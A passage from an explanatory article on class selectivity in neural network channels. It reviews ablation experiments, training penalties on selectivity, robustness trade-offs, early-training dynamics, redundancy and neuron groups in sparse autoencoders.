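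In the CIFAR-10 networks, fixing a channel's response at its average did more damage than setting it to zero, although it seems the gentler change. This may be because many channels are off for most images, so later layers mostly received zeros from them during training. Channel A's average response, for example, is 0.1, a value it never takes.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity index and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Highly selective channels were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either, and mutual information predicted damage no better than the index did.

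Depth alone could produce a negative correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage done by ablating it. Selectivity rose with depth, and ablation did more damage in early layers, so pooling the layers would make selective channels look less important even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore also looked at the layers separately. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

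Ablation to zero is also biased against selective channels, because it changes nothing for images on which the channel is already off. Among the invented channels, ablating B can affect 20 images, A 100, C 500 and D 900. Their selectivity indices run in the opposite order, from 1.00 for B to 0.06 for D. If the four channels mattered equally to each image that activated them, the least selective channel would look the most important by average loss.

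The damage from removing a filter can still be predicted from the total size of its weights, as researchers who shrink networks this way had already found. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between total weight size and selectivity in the ImageNet network, and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a channel from a network that learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective channels in the first place. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by adding a term to the training loss:

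loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity index.

They averaged the index over the channels in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many channels didn't dominate. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. The method needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, as the class selectivity index does, so a Jaccard index with a hard activation cutoff would need some modification.

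Suppose α is −1 and the mean index is 0.35. Reducing the index to 0.22 lowers the total loss by 0.13 if the classification loss stays the same. The classification loss for an image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the change also reduced a typical p from 0.50 to 0.44, the classification loss would rise by about 0.13 and cancel the gain. Training therefore reduces selectivity when doing so lowers the selectivity term by more than it raises the classification loss.

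On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, an 18-layer network with no penalty had a mean index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Once the index went below about 0.10, accuracy fell increasingly below the no-penalty level. Each figure is an average over 20 networks trained from different random starting points.

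The other networks did not show the gain of two percentage points. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two points. In a version of VGG-16, a tenfold reduction lowered accuracy by about one point. In general, then, these networks learned more selectivity than they needed. The evidence for the stronger claim that selectivity held accuracy back comes from one network on one dataset.

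Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers reproduced much of the benefit on Tiny ImageNet and did little or no harm on CIFAR-10. Penalising it in only the last three raised accuracy by less than half a point on Tiny ImageNet and reduced it on CIFAR-10. Selectivity seems more useful near the output, where the network has to produce a class prediction.

### Whether the penalty removed selectivity or hid it

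The penalty acts on individual channels, so a network could in principle satisfy it by spreading a selective response over several channels. Each channel would then look unselective, while a weighted combination of them would be as selective as before.

Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They compared layers with canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any reversible linear mixing of channels. If the penalty had only mixed the channels, a penalised network would have resembled an unpenalised one as closely as it resembled another penalised one. It resembled the unpenalised one less, except at the weakest penalty on Tiny ImageNet. They also searched each layer for the combinations of channels with the highest selectivity index. The highest values they could find fell as the penalty grew, but hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers, where combinations of channels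 remained selective even though individual channels did not.

The penalty lowered both the index and the channels' average precision over their strongest images (as many as the test set has per class). A simpler trick, adding a constant to all of a channel's responses, could have lowered the index but not the precision, because the channel would still separate the classes as well as before.

The index can also mislead when α is positive, because a network can raise it by making its channels respond to very few images. A channel that responds only to ten cats in the CIFAR-10 test set has an index of 1. Its precision over 1,000 images is only 0.11, because the remaining 990 places are filled by images that drew no response, about a tenth of which are cats. In the CIFAR-10 network, the index and precision diverged at large positive values of α, where many channels had become sparse.

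Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, α = 0.1. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy had dropped to about 25% by α = 5. Sparse activity doesn't explain the early decline. At α = 0.7, the CIFAR-10 network had lost five points of accuracy, yet most of its channels still responded to more than 80% of the images. Some channels had stopped responding to anything, but replacing the ReLU with a variant that lets some negative values through revived them without restoring accuracy.

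### Damaged images and deliberate attacks

All these accuracies are for clean test images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, tested the same kinds of network on altered images and found that the effect of selectivity on accuracy depended on the source of the alterations.

Penalising selectivity raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet pictures with ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, by up to 4%. Part of that gain could reflect better accuracy on clean pictures, so the researchers also divided accuracy on corrupted pictures by accuracy on clean ones. At the highest severity, this ratio improved for 12 of the 15 types of corruption.

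Networks with less selectivity lost more accuracy under adversarial attacks, which use the network's own gradients to find a tiny change to the pixels that increases the loss as much as possible. This was true of both attacks tested, one that takes a single step and one that repeats the step many times. The less selective networks' outputs were also more sensitive to small changes in the input, and the attacks altered their early layers along more independent directions. Leavitt and Morcos describe a trade-off in which spreading class information over many channels dilutes random damage but makes the network easier to attack. They call selectivity "harmful" in the title of their other paper, but that is wrong for a network that has to withstand attacks.

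### Selectivity in the first epoch

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examined the course of training to find out why networks learn so much selectivity if they can do without it. Leavitt and Morcos are two of its five authors, so the paper is partly a response to their own earlier work. The researchers trained 50-layer networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured selectivity after each epoch.

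Selectivity jumped during the first epoch in all four of the network's modules (successive groups of layers). In the first three modules it fell over the next few epochs and then leveled off, but in the last module it stayed high.

At each stage of training, the researchers disabled more and more channels, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Throughout training, disabling selective channels did more damage than disabling random ones in the last module, and less damage in the three earlier modules. In those earlier modules, disabling selective channels did more damage in the first epochs than later, though this pattern was clear in only two of them and weak in the other.

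They then applied the selectivity penalty to the first three modules, with α = −20. When the penalty was on from the start, the network learned less well and never fully caught up. When it began after the first epoch or later, accuracy was almost the same as without it, so the harm came from the first epoch alone. Switching the penalty off after a few epochs let the network recover, but recovery took more than 20 further epochs. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

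Ranadive and colleagues suggest that an untrained network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so early and late layers learn crude class detectors together, and the later ones build on the earlier ones. As evidence, they found that the early and late modules represented images similarly during the first epochs and much less similarly afterwards. On this account, the selective channels in the early layers of a trained network are mostly left over from early training. They present this explanation as speculation and say the mechanism is not yet understood.

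The penalty might disrupt the first epoch because it is strong enough to compete with a classification signal that has barely begun to shape the weights, and not because early selectivity is essential. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9. With α = −20, a mean selectivity index of 0.3 would add 6 to that. Testing an equally strong penalty on some unrelated property would help distinguish between these explanations. At α = −1, there was little difference between starting the penalty immediately and starting it later, which is consistent with the 2020 results.

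### Four steps from "selective" to "important"

Suppose a channel has a high score for dogs, and someone concludes that the network needs it to recognise dogs. The inference takes four assumptions:

1. The channel responds to dogs reliably, and not just to a few of them.
2. Later layers use the response as evidence for dogs.
3. No other channels carry the same evidence.
4. The researcher's measurement would register the loss.

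The assumption about reliability is safer with some scores than with others. Channel B and the channel that responded to ten cats both have a selectivity index of 1, yet the network could hardly depend on either to find its class. A high Jaccard index is better evidence that the network can depend on a channel.

A 2026 experiment supports the assumption that later layers use the response, at least in a small network. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a convolutional network with 224 filters, trained on CIFAR-10. For every pair of classes, such as cat and truck, the researchers tried to change the network's prediction from one to the other by multiplying the responses of eight filters by 30, 50 or 70. They counted an edit as successful if the prediction switched to the target class and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1.

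| How the eight filters were chosen | Successful edits (of 270) |
|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% |
| By selectivity alone | 58.9% |
| By selectivity, among filters whose top class is the target | 76.3% |

Amplifying selective filters clearly pushes the output towards their classes. Requiring the target to be a filter's top class adds 17.4 percentage points, probably because a highly selective filter can have the target as only its second or third class, and amplifying it then promotes a different class. But the edits raise responses to 30 times their normal strength, far beyond anything the later layers receive in practice, so the filters may affect the output less for an ordinary photograph.

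### Other channels can carry the same evidence

Suppose the next layer detects a dog whenever the sum of channel A and an exact copy of A is at least 1. Disabling either channel alone changes nothing, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though disabling both removes the evidence for a dog.

Dropout encourages such copies by silencing a random share of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained networks to memorise randomly assigned labels, using dropout rates of 10%, 20% or 30%. The trained networks tolerated ablation of up to roughly the same share of units and then deteriorated quickly. The researchers suggest that a memorising network makes only as many copies as dropout forces it to. Networks that generalised better also depended less on single units. Among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best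 on new images withstood progressive ablation better than the five that did worst.

Redundancy may explain a conflict in the older literature. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) confirmed that selective units matter little when ablated one at a time, but when they ablated units cumulatively, they found signs that selectivity is beneficial.

In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested which of the 1,024 channels in V-JEPA2, a model trained on video, distinguish the moment a hand touches an object from a moment half a second earlier. They scored each channel by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen touch gets a higher value on that channel than a randomly chosen non-touch, so 0.5 is chance. They repeated the ranking on different splits of the data to see which channels consistently scored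 well.

Channel 407 was among the 50 best in all 20 splits at layer 22 and in all 10 at layer 23, but not at any of the five other layers tested. When Jin and colleagues replaced its values at layer 22 with their average, the AUROC of a simple classifier that reads all the channels fell by 0.00059. Masking a random channel instead lowered it by 0.00061.

Masking the 50 best channels together at layer 22, however, reduced the classifier's performance by 0.062 more than masking 50 random ones. When the researchers trained a new classifier on the masked data, the difference shrank to 0.001, so the remaining 974 channels contained nearly all the same information. The original classifier relied on the 50 channels as a group, but it could have relied on others.

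The experiment masked saved responses, which a separate classifier then read, and changed nothing inside V-JEPA2. It therefore shows that the classifier does not need channel 407 to detect touch at that layer, but it does not show whether the model's later layers make some special use of the channel.

### Damage to one class can disappear in the average

If removing some channels made a network unable to recognise one of 1,000 equally common classes, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would probably call those channels unimportant.

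In the small CIFAR-10 network, zeroing the filters most selective for a class greatly reduced accuracy on that class, but overall accuracy could hide this damage. For each class, the researchers took 100 correctly classified images and set the eight filters most selective for that class to zero. Accuracy on those images fell from 100% to 61.7%, averaged over the ten classes. Zeroing eight random filters lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. If the selective filters affected only their own class, the 38.3-point drop would average 3.8 points over all ten classes, almost the same as for random filters.

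The gap between selective and random filters grew from 11.2 points with three filters to 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight, so the classes depend on groups of filters. Deer were an exception, with a gap of only 4.7 points. The researchers note that fewer filters were selective for deer than for any other class. The network is very small, with 224 filters for ten classes, and may have little room for redundant filters. The same test on a large model could well give a smaller gap.

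Leavitt and Morcos report that Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that ablating a class-selective unit reduced accuracy on particular classes, but often improved it on others enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. This would be expected if classes compete for the network's single answer. When evidence for "wolf" disappears, the network will correctly classify some huskies that it used to call wolves. The class that lost accuracy was not always the one for which the unit was selective. The output may depend more on a unit's response to another class than on its response to the preferred one, as it could for the polysemantic channel for clocks and cauliflowers.

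Morcos and colleagues found that a channel's selectivity doesn't predict how much the average loss rises when the channel is removed. Selective channels could still be important to their own classes, but the finding rules out using the selectivity index to decide which channels can be removed with little overall effect.

### Unselective channels can matter together

Nor does low selectivity show that a channel is unimportant. For example, several channels might each be on for all 100 dog images and a random half of the 900 other images. Each has a selectivity index of about 0.33 and a precision of 0.18. Three of these channels are all on for every dog image and about 112 others, which gives a combined precision of 0.47. With seven channels, only about seven other images remain, and precision rises to 0.93.

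A later layer can easily combine unselective channels to recognise a class. For three on/off channels x, y and z, the unit ReLU(x + y + z − 2) is on only if all three are. If a researcher sets x to zero, the sum never exceeds 2 and the unit never turns on, so x is indispensable for recognising dogs even though it is unselective. If x is fixed at 1 instead, the unit still finds every dog, but its false alarms double. In a code like this, a channel's apparent importance depends heavily on the value at which the researcher fixes it.

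Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study such combinations in sparse autoencoders in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Like the methods that compare activation sets with classes, they treat a concept as a set of inputs, and they count an input as selected if it turns on every neuron in a group. A ReLU neuron is on for all points on one side of a flat boundary, so a single neuron can pick out a class exactly only if one such boundary separates the whole class from everything else. Several neurons together can isolate a class surrounded by other classes. They cannot do this if points from other classes lie between members of the class, because the region where all the neurons are on contains the straight line between any two of its points.

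They demonstrated this with artificial clusters of points in two dimensions. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single neuron had an F1 (Dice) score of 0.41, and a group of seven reached 0.89. The equivalent Jaccard scores are 0.25 and 0.80. On photographs, five neurons together raised the F1 score for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. Adding neurons doesn't always help, because each one can also exclude members of the class. In very sparse autoencoders, the score typically fell as the group grew.

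Whether a concept is best matched by one neuron or a group depends partly on the autoencoder's design. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 concepts, made up of ten image classes and five review ratings. With a ReLU autoencoder, 13 of the 15 got their best score from more than one neuron. But when they included a second design, which keeps only the k strongest neurons on for each input, 12 of the 15 got their best overall score from a single neuron in that design. Competition between the neurons adds extra boundaries, so a neuron that looks selective by itself owes part of its selectivity to the others. These scores measure how well a group matches a concept. To find out whether a network uses the group, a researcher would have to disable its neurons together and see which classes the network recognizes less well.
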